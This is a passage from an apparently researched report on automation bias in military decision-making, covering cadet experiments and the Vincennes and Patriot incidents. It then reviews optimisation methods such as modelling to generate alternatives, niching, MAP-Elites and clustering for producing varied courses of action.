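The obvious rival explanation is skill. The public got 52% of the practice rounds right, barely better than chance. They had attended university and had as long as they wanted to compare each picture with a guide, so some of them may not have been trying. Cadets got 77% right, so they could usually see for themselves when the AI was wrong. If a participant is guessing and a well-tested algorithm disagrees, following the algorithm is a reasonable choice and not a sign of bias.

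The regression tries to account for skill by controlling for practice scores, along with age, sex, attitudes to AI and AI background. Cadets still have about 60% lower odds of following wrong advice, and the practice score makes no detectable difference. This is weaker evidence against the skill explanation than it seems, for two reasons. First, a score from five rounds is a crude measure of ability. Second, skilled participants are harder to talk out of a right answer, but they also start with a right answer more often, which gives them more chances to be talked out of one. These two effects can cancel, so the practice score may appear not to matter even if skill does.

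The same point makes the cadets look better at resisting wrong advice. If practice accuracy carried over to the real rounds, 77% of cadets and only 52% of the public would have had the right answer before receiving wrong advice. Dividing the 8.3% and 18.2% by those shares suggests that wrong advice led about 11% of correct cadets to abandon their answer, compared with 35% of correct members of the public. Many of the public's correct answers were presumably lucky guesses.

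The two groups also took the survey three years apart, the public in 2022, the year ChatGPT came out, and the cadets in 2025. Kahn and colleagues argue that this doesn't matter, because recognising an aircraft takes no knowledge of technology and because the average person still knows little about AI. But they also say that some of the cadets' higher AI scores are "undoubtedly due" to greater exposure to AI tools since the first survey. About 14% of the cadets answered both AI quiz questions correctly, compared with 0.3% of the original 9,000 respondents. Cadets were also more sceptical of AI's abilities. More of them disagreed than agreed that AI is more accurate than humans, by 7 percentage points, whereas the public agreed by a margin of 27 points. Civilian students surveyed in 2025 might have shown some of the same scepticism.

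The two groups also differed in nationality, since the cadets attended an American academy and the public came from nine countries. The regression doesn't adjust for country. Fewer than half of the cadets who got the email took part, and the task they worked on was close to their future job.

There is decent evidence that these cadets were less easily misled than civilians of their age, but hardly any about why. A trial that gave AI training to some cadets and withheld it from others would be far more informative. Even then, results from cadets in their early twenties identifying aircraft on a screen might not apply to a sleep-deprived division staff. Kahn and colleagues call for tests on mid-career and senior officers. Their experiment also didn't measure errors of omission, because participants who received no advice couldn't revise their answers.

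### Two stories about the USS *Vincennes*

Writers on automation bias often cite the American cruiser *Vincennes*, which shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf on 3 July 1988 and killed all 290 people aboard. They disagree about what it illustrates. French and Lindsay write that the ship's Aegis combat system misidentified the airliner as an Iranian F-14 fighter, and that nobody in a command crew of eighteen disagreed with the computer. Kahn and colleagues write that Aegis correctly identified a civilian airliner and the crew overrode it. The first account would be a case of automation bias, and the second something like algorithm aversion.

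The US Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988) supports neither. Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, wrote in his endorsement of the findings that Aegis "was never advertised as being capable of identifying the type of aircraft". People had to make that judgement. The ship's data tapes show that Aegis tracked the airliner and recorded its height, speed and transponder signals accurately.

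The airliner took off late, from an airport that the Iranian military also used, while the *Vincennes* was in a gunfight with Iranian small boats. An operator selected the aircraft on his console to read its transponder, but the area the console was listening to did not move with the aircraft. It stayed near the airport for almost 90 seconds, and the console picked up a military code called Mode II. The signal probably came from a military aircraft on the ground there, carried unusually far by the weather conditions. The operator attributed it to the airliner and announced that it was an F-14. The ship's main command system had no Mode II signal for the airliner.

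According to the Naval History and Heritage Command's *The Fog of War*, the officer coordinating air defence had a sailor check the schedule of civilian flights. The sailor found no match, partly because the control room was dark, the time zones differed and the flight had left late. One officer did suggest that the aircraft might be commercial, contrary to the story that the crew stayed silent.

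In the last minute or so, another crew member kept reporting that the aircraft was descending towards the ship, although his own console showed it climbing. The captain's air-warfare adviser passed the reports on without checking the readout in front of him, and later said he had no reason to doubt people he knew were reliable. The captain, who had known about the aircraft for less than four minutes, fired. The investigators thought that if the captain had relied on the ship's command system alone, he "might not have engaged".

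The crew therefore misread one machine, failed to look at another and trusted each other. The second of the two popular versions is closer to the truth, because the main system's data were right and the crew acted against them, but nobody weighed those data and rejected them. Navy medical specialists who advised the investigation called what happened "scenario fulfillment", meaning that once the crew had decided the aircraft was an F-14, they distorted later information to fit.

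Senior officers disagreed about how much each mistake mattered. Crowe believed the crew would probably have acted the same way without the F-14 label, because the aircraft would still have been "unidentified assumed hostile". General George Crist, who headed US Central Command, thought the last report of a descent may have been pivotal. Because the US military was investigating itself, its verdict that nobody was culpable calls for caution. Its account of the altitude and the transponder codes is harder to dispute because it rests on second-by-second recordings.

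Display design played a part, which both popular versions leave out. The captain's large screens couldn't show an aircraft's altitude in real time, and Crowe recommended adding a way to mark a contact as ascending or descending. This marking would have shown the captain the most useful piece of contrary evidence as he made his decision.

The 2003 Patriot accidents are a better example of automation bias. During the invasion of Iraq, US Patriot missile batteries shot down two allied aircraft after the system mistook them for enemy missiles, killing three people by Horowitz and Kahn's count. The soldiers could veto the system's decisions, but French and Lindsay, drawing on the writer Peter Singer, say they were unwilling to overrule what they saw as the computer's better judgement. Horowitz and Kahn describe a more complicated series of human and machine failures, in which the organisation's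 normal practice was to leave the system in its automated settings.

Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024) focus mainly on that organisational element in *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, contrasting the Army's management of Patriot with the Navy's management of Aegis. In their view, the Army's approach leaned towards trusting the system and the Navy's towards trusting the human, and both produced disasters. They conclude that doctrine, training and certification can build a bias into a whole organisation, whatever the temperament of the person at the console. An aircraft-recognition test on individual cadets can't detect that kind of bias. A headquarters that requires staff to justify in writing any departure from the software's plan, for example, will get a lot of agreement even from sceptics.

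### What makes the bias worse, and what reduces it

Highly accurate software can make people worse at catching its mistakes. Kahn and colleagues quote a 2016 review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, which reported that people made significantly more automation-bias errors with an aid that was always highly accurate than with one whose accuracy varied. Checking a machine that is nearly always right feels like a waste of time because the check usually finds no errors.

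A more accurate planning system can still be the better choice for an army, even if its users are less suspicious of it. Suppose one system is right 99 times in 100 and its users accept 80% of its bad plans, while another is right 80 times in 100 and its users accept only 40% of the bad ones. The first leads to 0.8 bad decisions per hundred plans, and the second to 8. But the better system's accuracy may not last. It could perform very well in exercises and then face an enemy who does something new, after the staff has stopped checking its plans.

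Telling people to check a machine's advice has little effect. In a second experiment with the cockpit simulation, Skitka tested 144 students, some working alone and some in pairs. She told one group that they could verify the aid's instructions and another that they must. She taught a third group about automation bias and the two kinds of error it causes, and also told them to verify. For half the participants, the word "Verify" appeared on the screen with every instruction.

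The on-screen prompt had no effect, and neither did a second crew member who had been told to help watch the instruments but also had arithmetic problems to do. The order to verify brought no significant improvement. Only the lesson about bias helped. It cut the number of wrong instructions that people obeyed from 3.84 out of six to 2.59, which is still high for people who had just had the problem explained to them. It did not reduce errors of omission, probably because people can learn to question an instruction they see but find it much harder to keep looking for something that nobody has mentioned.

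Holding people accountable for their performance has had mixed results. Mosier, Skitka and Heers tested professional pilots of aircraft with electronic cockpit displays and found that imposing accountability made no significant difference. Pilots who said they felt accountable did check the automation more often and made fewer errors. But conscientious pilots may both feel more accountable and check more, in which case a commander who announces that everyone is accountable will change very little.

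According to Kahn and colleagues' summary of a more recent review, by Romeo and Conti (2025), the most effective software designs get people to engage critically with the machine's output and verify it independently. Explanations are less dependable, because ones that are too simple or too hard to follow can increase misplaced trust, particularly among people who know little about AI. A planning program that adds a fluent paragraph on why its plan is best could easily make this problem worse.

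The most relevant evidence for showing several plans comes from a little-known part of Skitka's report, in which 70 students imagined flying an airliner with one failing engine. The computer indicated that engine 1 was failing, and the gauges indicated engine 2. The students chose between them 18 times, with varying stated reliabilities for each source and the nearest airport either close or far away. They favoured neither source overall, averaging 0.01 on a scale from −1 (always the gauges) to +1 (always the computer). They mostly chose the more reliable source and split about evenly when the two were equally reliable, although some individuals consistently leaned one way or the other.

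Skitka concluded that people in the cockpit simulation followed wrong instructions because they never looked at the gauges, rather than because they looked and decided to believe the computer. If she is right, showing a competing answer beside the machine's recommendation, with equal prominence, should remove much of the bias. But her students were reading a story at their own pace and had an exact reliability figure for each source. Nobody can give a commander such a figure for a plan to cross a particular river against an enemy who hasn't yet reacted.

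## How can software find plans that are good and also different?

If software scores every candidate plan and shows a commander the top three, those three are usually the same plan with small changes.

### Why the top plans are near-copies

Six invented plans for the river town serve as an example. Each has an axis of attack, a time of day and a main arm, and the software has given each a score between 0 and 1.

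| Plan | Axis | Timing | Main arm | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | North | Night | Armour | 0.80 |
| B | North | Night | Infantry | 0.79 |
| C | North | Day | Armour | 0.78 |
| D | South | Day | Infantry | 0.74 |
| E | Centre | Night | Infantry | 0.73 |
| F | South | Night | Armour | 0.60 |

A simple diversity measure counts the features on which two plans differ. A and B differ only in their main arm, so their distance is 1. A and D differ on all three features, so their distance is 3. The top three plans, A, B and C, have a mean score of 0.79. All three attack from the north, and the distances between them are 1, 1 and 2, a mean of 1.33 out of a possible 3.

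Real plans contain many more details, which makes the problem worse. Suppose each of these plans also involves ten minor yes-or-no choices, such as which of two similar companies leads, and changing any one of them lowers the score by at most 0.001. Plan A then has 2¹⁰ = 1,024 versions, all scoring at least 0.79. B and C also have 1,024 versions each, all scoring at least 0.77. Plan D, the first that doesn't come from the north, is at best 3,073rd on the list.

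Ahanor, Medal and Trapp (2022), in *DiversiTree*, mention a routing problem and a facility location problem that each have more than 10,000 solutions within 1% of the best one. Some nearly identical plans are symmetric, meaning they differ only by swapping interchangeable parts. If two infantry companies are identical, sending the first left and the second right is formally a different plan from the reverse. *Bridging the Gap between Structural and Semantic Similarity in Diverse Planning* (2023) notes that symmetric plans can get in the way when a person has to review the results.

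However, *Modeling to Generate Alternatives* points out that solutions with nearly the same score can involve drastically different decisions. Such distinct solutions are hard to find among thousands of near-copies.

### Set a floor, then spread the choices

One approach has two steps. The software first collects the plans that clear a quality floor, then picks the most varied small group from among them. If z∗ is the best score and ε is the fraction of it that the user is willing to give up, the task is:

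> Among all plans with a score of at least (1 − ε)z∗, the software chooses the *k* plans that maximise *D*, the diversity of the set.

Researchers in automated planning, the branch of AI that searches for sequences of actions, define the problem in almost the same way. *Polyscene* (Abdelwahed, Espasa and Meneguzzi, 2026) gives the planner a limit on cost, a maximum number of plans and a function that scores the diversity of a set of plans. The planner must either maximise that score or reach a given threshold.

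In the example, setting ε at 10% puts the floor at 0.72, which removes F. The software starts with A and repeatedly adds the plan farthest from those already chosen. It adds D first, at distance 3, and then E, which is 2 away from both A and D, while B and C are each only 1 away from A. The resulting set of A, D and E gives the commander one attack from each direction. The distances between the plans are 3, 2 and 2, with a mean of 2.33. Their mean score is 0.757, so the extra variety lowers the average score by 0.033.

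Adding the farthest plan each time is a greedy method, meaning that it makes the best choice at each step and never goes back. In this example it finds the best set. Of the ten possible sets of three above the floor, only C, D, E has an equally high mean distance, and its mean score is lower. Greedy methods can miss the best set in larger problems, but checking every set quickly becomes impractical, since ten thousand plans contain about 167 billion sets of three. Ahanor and colleagues report that earlier attempts to solve the selection step exactly ran out of memory or hit a ten-day time limit on the largest problems. *Behaviour Planning* (2024) describes greedy selection as one of the methods also used for automated planners.

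The result also depends on how the software combines the distances between plans into one number. *Planning with Partial Preference Models* (2011) lists three options: the smallest distance between any two plans in the set, the largest, and the average. The sets A, C, E and B, C, D both have an average distance of 2, even though A and C are the same armoured attack from the north at different times of day, while every pair in B, C, D differs in two ways. The largest distance is an even worse guide, because the set A, B, D gets the maximum score although A and B are nearly identical. The smallest distance is probably the most useful of the three for a commander, because it is low whenever any two plans are nearly the same.

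The two-step approach fails if the first step collects only versions of the same plan. In about half the test problems in one earlier study, more than 10,000 solutions met the minimum quality, so the researchers passed only the first 10,000 to the selection step. If those were all versions of plan A, no selection method could recover plan D. Ahanor and colleagues built diversity into the search itself by making it favour parts of the problem that differed from the solutions already found. On 36 standard test problems, their sets were up to 190% more diverse than those of a leading existing method, and the running time stayed within about 15% of an ordinary search.

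### Modelling to generate alternatives

MGA avoids the long list altogether. It solves the same optimisation problem several times, with a new aim each time. The Illinois group's original version, called Hop, Skip and Jump, works like this when higher scores are better:

1. Find the best plan and its score, z∗.
2. Add a new rule that every later plan must score at least (1 − ε)z∗.
3. List the elements that the best plan uses, such as its bridges, roads and units.
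4. Find the plan that obeys all the original rules and the new one while using as little as possible of anything on the list.
5. Add that plan's elements to the list and repeat step 4 until nothing new appears.

If *x*ⱼ is the amount of element *j* that a plan uses and *K* is the list, step 4 amounts to:

> Minimise the sum of *x*ⱼ over all *j* in *K*, subject to the original constraints and score(*x*) ≥ (1 − ε)z∗.

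The score is now a constraint instead of the goal. When the model measures cost, a plan's cost must be at most (1 + ε) times the lowest possible cost.

For the six plans, the method starts with A and lists north, night and armour. D uses none of these, so it comes second, and south, day and infantry join the list. B and C now use three listed elements each, but E uses only two because "centre" is new, so it comes third. The method then stops because every element has appeared at least once. It returns A, D and E, the same set as before.

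Chang and colleagues tried the method on a hypothetical sewage system with 15 sources of wastewater, 12 possible sites for treatment plants and 15 possible connecting sewers. They allowed costs to rise by 10%.

| Design | Treatment plants | Connecting sewers | Annual cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheapest | 6 | 9 | $1,917,000 |
| Second | 9 | 7 | $2,076,000 |
| Third | 11 | 4 | $2,108,000 |

The second design cost about 8% more than the cheapest one but differed from it in 23 of the 24 plant and sewer locations that could change.

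More slack didn't always make the designs more varied. With 5% slack, the method found four designs, and the second differed from the first in 16 locations instead of 23. Doubling the slack from 10% to 20% didn't change the second design and changed the third only a little.

In MGA, "different" means using few of the elements that earlier plans used, so the outcome depends on which elements the modeller chooses to count. Chang and colleagues first counted the capacity of each plant and sewer. When they instead counted only whether each one existed, the third design differed from the first in just two locations. The earlier designs had already used most of the possible sites and sewers, so avoiding those elements mainly meant building fewer plants and sewers, which led back to the compact first design.

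*ORACLE* (Turan, Moret and Bardow, 2025) shows that most later MGA methods minimise a weighted sum of the decisions, within the cost limit, and differ only in how they choose the weights. Hop, Skip and Jump weights each element by the number of earlier solutions that used it. Other methods pick weights at random, or push one decision at a time to its lowest and highest possible value.

The choice of method matters a great deal. Turan and colleagues tested several methods on a model of Switzerland's energy system in 2050, looking at the capacities of six kinds of power station. To measure coverage, they calculated how far an acceptable design might be from the region a method had already mapped. Hop, Skip and Jump barely reduced this gap in 200 runs. Random weights and the one-at-a-time method cut it from 40 gigawatts to around 4.5. Turan and colleagues' own method, ORACLE, searches where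 the gap is largest and brought it below 0.1 gigawatts in 144 runs.

The gaps could have misled policymakers. A design with plenty of wind, gas and solar power was within the cost limit, but someone looking only at the Hop, Skip and Jump designs might conclude that building a lot of wind power leaves no room for the other two.

ORACLE can guarantee its coverage only for convex problems, in which any blend of two acceptable solutions is also acceptable. For example, a country can build half of one energy plan and half of another. The guarantee doesn't apply to most choices between courses of action, because a brigade usually can't combine half of a dawn attack over the north bridge with half of a midnight attack by boat.

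### Pareto fronts

A planner with several objectives can also show plans from the Pareto front. Plans then count as different if they trade off the objectives differently, so the people who choose the objectives decide which differences count. With a single score there is nothing to trade off, so the Pareto front in the six-plan example contains only plan A.

Suppose the software instead judges plans on speed and casualties. The northern attack takes 10 hours and results in 40 casualties. With a longer bombardment beforehand, it takes 10.5 hours and results in 39, and with a still longer one, 11 hours and 38. All three versions are on the front unless some other plan beats them, but the commander has only one idea to consider. Chang and colleagues make the same complaint about fronts in water planning. They note that an earlier researcher filtered out similar solutions, but compared them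 only by their scores on the objectives. Such a filter would discard a night crossing by boat if its time and casualties matched those of the dawn attack over the bridge.

The front also sets no minimum standard of quality. A plan that takes 60 hours stays on it if no other plan has casualties as low, even if the operation must end within 24 hours. Adding objectives gives a poor plan more ways to be best at something. A better design would set a minimum standard for each objective, then select plans from the front that differ in axis, timing and units. This would still miss good plans that are not on the front, some of which MGA can find.

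### Genetic algorithms with niching

A genetic algorithm keeps a population of candidate plans. It repeatedly copies the better ones, changes the copies at random or combines parts of two, and discards the weaker results. It can work even when the only way to score a plan is to run a simulation. Mouret and Clune (2015), in *Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites*, observe that such algorithms still tend to settle on one or a few good solutions early in the search, which would leave the commander with many versions of the same plan.

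Niching counters this by making it a disadvantage for a plan to resemble many others. In a well-known form called fitness sharing, which David Goldberg and Jon Richardson proposed in 1987, plans that are close together have to share their score:

> Shared score of plan *i* = score of *i* ÷ the sum of sh(*d*) over every plan in the population

Here *d* is the distance from plan *i* to the other plan. The function sh(*d*) equals 1 − *d*/σ if *d* is less than a chosen radius σ, and 0 otherwise. The sum includes plan *i* itself, at distance 0, so it is always at least 1.

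With a radius of 2, each plan at distance 1 adds 0.5 to the sum. Plan A has three such neighbours, B, C and F, so its shared score is 0.80 ÷ 2.5 = 0.32. D has none and keeps its score of 0.74. Ranking the plans by shared score gives D, C, E, F, B, A. The best plan, A, comes last, behind one with a score of only 0.60.

This is a sensible way to steer a search, because the algorithm already has plenty of plans like A and would learn more by exploring around D. But it would be a terrible ranking to show a commander. Software that uses niching should keep a separate copy of the best plan it finds and apply the quality floor to the original scores at the end.

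This method treats a plan as different if it has few close neighbours. The programmer defines "close" by choosing the distance function and the radius, σ. If σ is 1 or less, no two of the six plans are close enough to have to share anything, so niching has no effect.

### Quality-diversity search

Quality-diversity algorithms look for the best solution of each kind. The best-known one is MAP-Elites, which Mouret and Clune described in 2015. The user first chooses a way to score solutions and a few features of interest, then divides the range of each feature into intervals to make a grid. The algorithm proceeds as follows:

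1. Generate some plans at random, score them, and place each in the grid cell that matches its features. If two land in the same cell, keep the better one.
2. Pick an occupied cell at random and make a changed copy of its plan.
3. Score the copy and work out which cell it belongs to.
4. Put it there if the cell is empty or if it beats the current occupant.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until time runs out.

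*Quality Diversity through Human Feedback* (Ding, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) defines the goal as the sum, over all cells, of the highest score that any solution with that cell's features can reach. A plan therefore competes only with plans in its own cell, so a mediocre southern attack can be kept however good the northern ones are. It may also be a useful starting point for other plans. Mouret and Clune found that changing a solution from one cell sometimes produces the best solution for another, which helps the search escape dead ends.

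With axis and timing as the features, the six plans fill the grid like this:

| | Night | Day |
|---|---|---|
| **North** | A (0.80) | C (0.78) |
| **Centre** | E (0.73) | empty |
| **South** | F (0.60) | D (0.74) |

The software drops B because A is a better plan in the same cell, and keeps F because no other plan is in its cell. F is a poor plan to recommend, but the commander can learn from it that the best night attack found in the south is much worse than the best daytime one. Mouret and Clune call this "illumination" of the possibilities, and a short list of recommended plans can't provide it.

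The choice of features largely determines which plans the algorithm returns. If the grid uses only the axis, it has three cells and the algorithm returns A, D and E. If the grid uses only the timing, the algorithm returns A and C, both from the north. If it uses only the main arm, the algorithm returns A and B, also both from the north. The commander, or someone who knows what the commander cares about, should choose the features.

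Mouret and Clune give two possible reasons for an empty cell. There may be no solution with those features, or the search may have failed to find one. A commander who sees no plan for a daytime attack in the centre could easily assume that the software had ruled such an attack out, when it may just not have found a plan for one.

Plans in different cells may also have more in common than their features suggest. Vassiliades and Mouret (2018), in *Discovering the Elite Hypervolume by Leveraging Interspecies Correlation*, argued that the best solutions across a grid share many traits, so they are likely to occupy one small part of the full range of designs. They used this similarity to speed up the search. For a commander, the similarity could be a weakness, since the best northern, central and southern attacks might all depend on the same supply road.

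### Differences that no commander cares about

Counting features treats every difference as equally important. In the example, A and F differ in one feature, the axis, while B and C differ in two, timing and main arm. To a commander worried about the northern bridge, A and F are far more different than B and C, because losing the bridge would wreck both B and C. Counting the axis as three features would fix this case, but someone has to know that the axis matters most.

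Irrelevant features cause a bigger problem. Suppose the software also records the site of the command post, the radio frequencies and the refuelling point. Two copies of plan A that differ only in these three features would be at distance 3, as far apart as A and D were under the original measure. A search that maximises diversity will easily find such copies, because trivial changes barely affect a plan's score.

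Chang and colleagues warn that their measures of difference between plans don't account for how far apart two locations are, so moving a crossing 300 metres upstream counts as much as moving it 30 kilometres. They also show that reasonable formulas can give different results. Suppose plan P sends no companies along one road and ten along another, written (0, 10), while plan Q is (0, 0) and plan R is (5, 5). Adding up the changes makes Q and R equally far from P, at 10 each. Straight-line distance gives 10 for Q but only 7.07 for R, because it puts more weight on one large change than on several small ones. Chang and colleagues think each analyst or decision maker may want their own measure, and they also compared designs by eye.

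In energy planning, *Value-focused modelling to generate alternatives* reports that MGA usually runs without input from the people affected, so the modellers' choices determine how the solutions vary. There are at least two other ways to define difference.

Polyscene, a program by Abdelwahed and colleagues, generates chains of events for analysts who want to prepare for several possible futures. It treats two chains as different only if they end differently on factors the analyst has chosen. In an example based on the 1973 oil crisis, the factors are whether the oil cartel stays united and whether the region goes to war. These allow only four kinds of ending, however many routes lead to each. A commander's factors might be which bank the brigade holds at the end and whether the reserve is still free. Comparing endings removes trivial variations, but it would also treat an assault over the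 bridge and a night crossing by boat as the same plan if they ended in the same position.

Ding and colleagues instead learn the measure from people. A person sees three solutions and picks which of the last two is more like the first. A program then adjusts its distance measure so that solutions people find similar are close together. As the search discovers better solutions, people judge those too, because a measure learned from poor early solutions may not suit good ones. In robot-arm and maze tests, the learned measure performed about as well as one that experts had written by hand. Officers could compare plan sketches in the same way, without having to explain what makes two plans different. But they would need time to make the comparisons, and the measure would miss any differences they all overlook.

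### A floor that is too low or too high

Without a floor on scores, maximising diversity favours strange plans. For example, a seventh plan, G, might be a parachute drop from the west at dusk that scores 0.35 and shares no feature with the other six. If the software ignores the floor, the greedy method now picks A, D and G. The mean distance rises to the maximum of 3, but the mean score falls to 0.63, and the commander has two real plans and a "throwaway" of the kind that the Center for Army Lessons Learned warns against.

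A strict floor causes the opposite problem. Setting it 5% below the best score puts it at 0.76, which leaves only A, B and C. All three attack from the north, so no diversity measure can select a plan that attacks from anywhere else.

No formula gives the right value. Chang and colleagues say they set their 10% arbitrarily, and the same figure is still in use. *Revealing design archetypes and flexibility in e-molecule import pathways* (2025), for example, uses it for the cost of systems that import fuels made with electricity. There is some reason not to be too strict, because *G-ORACLE* (2026) cites research showing that a country's electricity system actually developed in a way that diverged substantially from the cheapest path.

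Setting the floor a percentage below the best score makes sense when scores are in money, but may mean nothing when the scale is invented. Adding 2 to every score in the example leaves the order of the plans and the gaps between them unchanged. But the best score becomes 2.80 and a floor 10% below it becomes 2.52, so Plan F, at 2.60, now qualifies. A military planner would do better to set floors in units with a clear meaning, such as no more than four extra hours or ten extra casualties.

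### Scores that are wrong

Every method here uses the score to decide which plans are good enough. If the scores could easily be off by 0.05, a floor of 0.72 admits E at 0.73 and rejects another plan at 0.71 over a difference smaller than the possible error. The software could admit plans whose likely range of scores includes the floor and mark them as uncertain.

Variety protects only against errors that affect something on which the plans differ. If the software overestimates the brigade's fuel supply, plans A, D and E may all fail.

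An error that lowers a plan's score is harder to catch. Suppose an old map wrongly marks the southern ford as impassable to tanks, so F scores 0.60 instead of 0.79. The floor removes F before the software considers diversity, so the commander never sees it. A MAP-Elites grid would display F in its cell, where an officer who had recently driven through the ford might question the score.

A war plan also has no single true score, because its success depends on what the enemy does. Anne, Turati and colleagues (2026), at the IT University of Copenhagen and armasuisse, the Swiss defence procurement agency, studied this problem in *Tournament Informed Adversarial Quality Diversity*. In their setup, the two sides' scores always add up to 1, so a high score can mean either that a plan is good or that the opposing plan is bad. The features used to tell plans apart can mislead too, since how a plan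 unfolds depends on both sides.

Suppose plan A scores 0.80 if the enemy defends along the river but 0.30 if the enemy blows up the northern bridge. Plan D scores 0.74 and 0.70. If both enemy plans are equally likely, A averages 0.55 and D averages 0.72. A floor set 10% below D's average is about 0.65, so plan A, which the software previously ranked first, no longer qualifies.

There may be no best plan against an opponent who adapts. In *AlphaStar*, Arulkumaran, Cully and Togelius (2019) make this point about StarCraft II, a strategy game in which Google DeepMind's AlphaStar program beat a professional player. The finished program was a set of complementary strategies, chosen to be hard to exploit.

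Anne and colleagues let two sides' plans evolve against each other in three simple games: Pong, a cat chasing a mouse, and a group of pursuers chasing evaders. Their original algorithm chose varied opponents by how they behaved. The new versions first played the candidates in a tournament against the other side's earlier plans, which led to better and more varied plans. One new version treated two opponents as different if they produced different rankings of the other side's plans. By that rule, an enemy plan deserves separate attention if it changes which course of action looks best.

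A tournament that tests 100 friendly plans against 100 enemy plans takes 10,000 simulated wargames. At CADET's speed of about 20 seconds each, they would take one laptop more than two days. Testing five friendly plans against three enemy plans would take about five minutes.

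## Which military systems generate several plans, and how?

Programs have searched for varied sets of battle plans since at least 1998, when Hayes and Schlabach's *FOX-GA* described Fox, a program for US Army staffs at brigade level and below. These staffs often had time to explore only a few courses of action (COAs), and sometimes only one. They also wanted plans with clearly different trade-offs, which an ordinary genetic algorithm tends not to produce.

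Fox stores a plan as 36 ones and zeros that record ten choices, such as which units take which route, when troops may bypass the enemy and how the commander uses the reserve. Its only scenario, a mechanised brigade attacking an enemy battalion, allowed about 45 billion valid plans. To score a plan, the program plays it against six scripted enemy plans, estimates the losses from the ratio of forces in each fight and averages the results. The user decides whether the score should reward ground captured or only damage to the enemy. Fox scored about 3,000 plans a minute on a 1990s workstation, while a staff needed 10 to 15 minutes to wargame one plan against one enemy plan by hand.

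Averaging scores favours plans that work in many situations, but it can hide a failure in one of them. A plan that scores 0.9 against five enemy plans and 0 against the sixth averages 0.75, so it ranks above a plan that scores 0.7 against all six. A commander who expects the sixth enemy plan would prefer the plan that scores 0.7.

Hayes and Schlabach decided in advance what would make two plans different, because they worried that groups found by the algorithm might make no sense to officers. In Fox, plans differ if they distribute the units differently over the approach routes. When two parent plans produce two new ones, Fox keeps the best of the four and the best remaining plan with a different distribution from the first. Officers can see this difference at a glance on a map. But Fox treats two plans with the same distribution as the same plan, even if one commits the reserve at dawn and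 the other holds it back for a counterattack.

Fox returned plans with 23 different distributions. A simpler search using the same wargame covered 45, but Fox's best plan for any given distribution was better. Hayes and Schlabach preferred Fox's result, arguing that people are generally better off choosing from a few good plans than from many mediocre ones. Fox shows the user the 10 to 20 highest-scoring plans. The user can replay their battles on the map and picks three to five for the staff to develop. In *Distributed course-of-action planning using genetic algorithms, XML, and JMS*, Ruda, Burge and colleagues (2001) later described an open software architecture, based on their work with Fox, that was meant to make such planners easier to extend to new scenarios.

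### Grouping thousands of placements into a few options

A newer Swedish method searches for plans first and deals with variety afterwards. *Autonomous generation of different courses of action in mechanized combat operations* (Schubert, Hansen and colleagues, 2025), from the Swedish Defence Research Agency, examines where a mechanised battalion should place its platoons once an operation is under way. In the test scenario, 16 enemy platoons advance across Rådmansö, near the town of Norrtälje. Fighting can take place in 14 areas, called boxes, along the enemy's routes.

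A plan assigns each friendly platoon to a box. With 16 platoons there are up to 14¹⁶, or about two billion billion, possible plans. The program starts with 256 plans spread evenly over the possibilities. It then makes new ones by moving one platoon in a good plan, usually to a nearby box, or by combining placements from two good plans. It simulates each new plan and keeps the best 256. With ten platoons, the search evaluates about 4,500 plans and takes seven or eight minutes on twelve processor cores.

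The simulation takes losses from US Army tables based on the balance of forces and on whether each side is attacking or defending. Leaving out terms that are the same for every plan, the score is:

> Value = 1.1 × enemy combat strength remaining − 0.2 × friendly combat strength remaining

Lower values are better, and a value below zero means the enemy has been stopped. These weights reflect a judgment about how many friendly losses are acceptable. Losing five friendly platoons adds 1.0 to the value, while letting one enemy platoon of equal strength through adds 1.1, so the program ranks the first outcome as better. A commander who needs the battalion for another battle the next day might disagree with that ranking.

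#### What counts as one option

Schubert and colleagues worry that a commander who sees only the top plan may ignore the system. Because many of the best plans look alike, the researchers group similar plans into clusters and show the best one from each.

The clustering program puts the first plan in a cluster of its own. It adds each later plan to the best-fitting cluster if the plan is similar enough to every member, and otherwise starts a new one. The result can therefore depend on the order of the plans and on how similar is similar enough. The program measures the difference between two plans as:

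> Difference = 1 − (1 − *d*/*n*) × (1 − *v*/*r*)

Here *d* is the number of platoons that the two plans put in different boxes, *n* is the total number of platoons, *v* is the difference between the plans' values, and *r* is the gap between the best and worst values found.

Suppose two plans for seven platoons differ in the position of one platoon. If the plans have the same value, their difference is 1 − 6/7, or 0.14. If their values differ by half the full range, it is 1 − 6/7 × 1/2, or 0.57. Two plans of equal value that differ in the positions of four platoons also score 0.57. The formula therefore counts a small change with a large effect on value as much as a major rearrangement with no effect, so two versions of the same idea can appear as separate options. Schubert and colleagues also describe a version that counts only the platoons' positions. They say it is better for finding out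 whether a small change matters, but they use the combined formula because it produces clusters of plans with similar values.

The program found 51 clusters for seven platoons and 44 for ten. It displays the ten best as circles, placing similar clusters close together. A bigger circle means more plans in the cluster, and the colour shows whether its best plan wins. With seven platoons, only two of the 51 clusters contained a winning plan, so eight of the ten displayed options were losing. A commander would want to know that there are only two ways to win, but a quality floor would have made that clearer.

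A label next to each circle gives the average number of platoons in each box. In the top cluster for seven platoons, box 12 has an average of 4.57 infantry platoons and 0.29 tank platoons. The force has only one tank platoon, so 0.29 means that four of the cluster's 14 plans put it there. The other ten each put it in one of four other boxes. The tank platoon's position therefore seems to matter much less than massing the infantry in box 12, which a commander could learn from the cluster but not from its best plan alone.

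The simulation ignores terrain and weather, and the enemy platoons follow fixed routes however the battle goes. All ten options are therefore good against the same enemy plan, and all of them might fail if the enemy took another road.

### Making the whole pool diverse at once

*Automated Generation of Diverse Courses of Actions for Multi-Agent Operations* (Poddar, Esfahani and colleagues, 2025) describes GenCOA, which searches for a whole pool of plans at once. GenCOA is for disaster response, search and rescue, and military missions. Each plan assigns tasks to agents, which can be robots, vehicles or human crews, and sets the order of the tasks. The tasks have locations and deadlines, but the model does not include an enemy.

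The program first decides who does what. It uses a genetic algorithm in which each candidate is a complete pool of plans, and it tries to maximise:

> Diversity of the pool + compatibility of the agents with their tasks

It measures the diversity of the pool by treating each plan as a point and adding up the lengths of the links in the minimum spanning tree, which is the shortest set of links that connects all the points.

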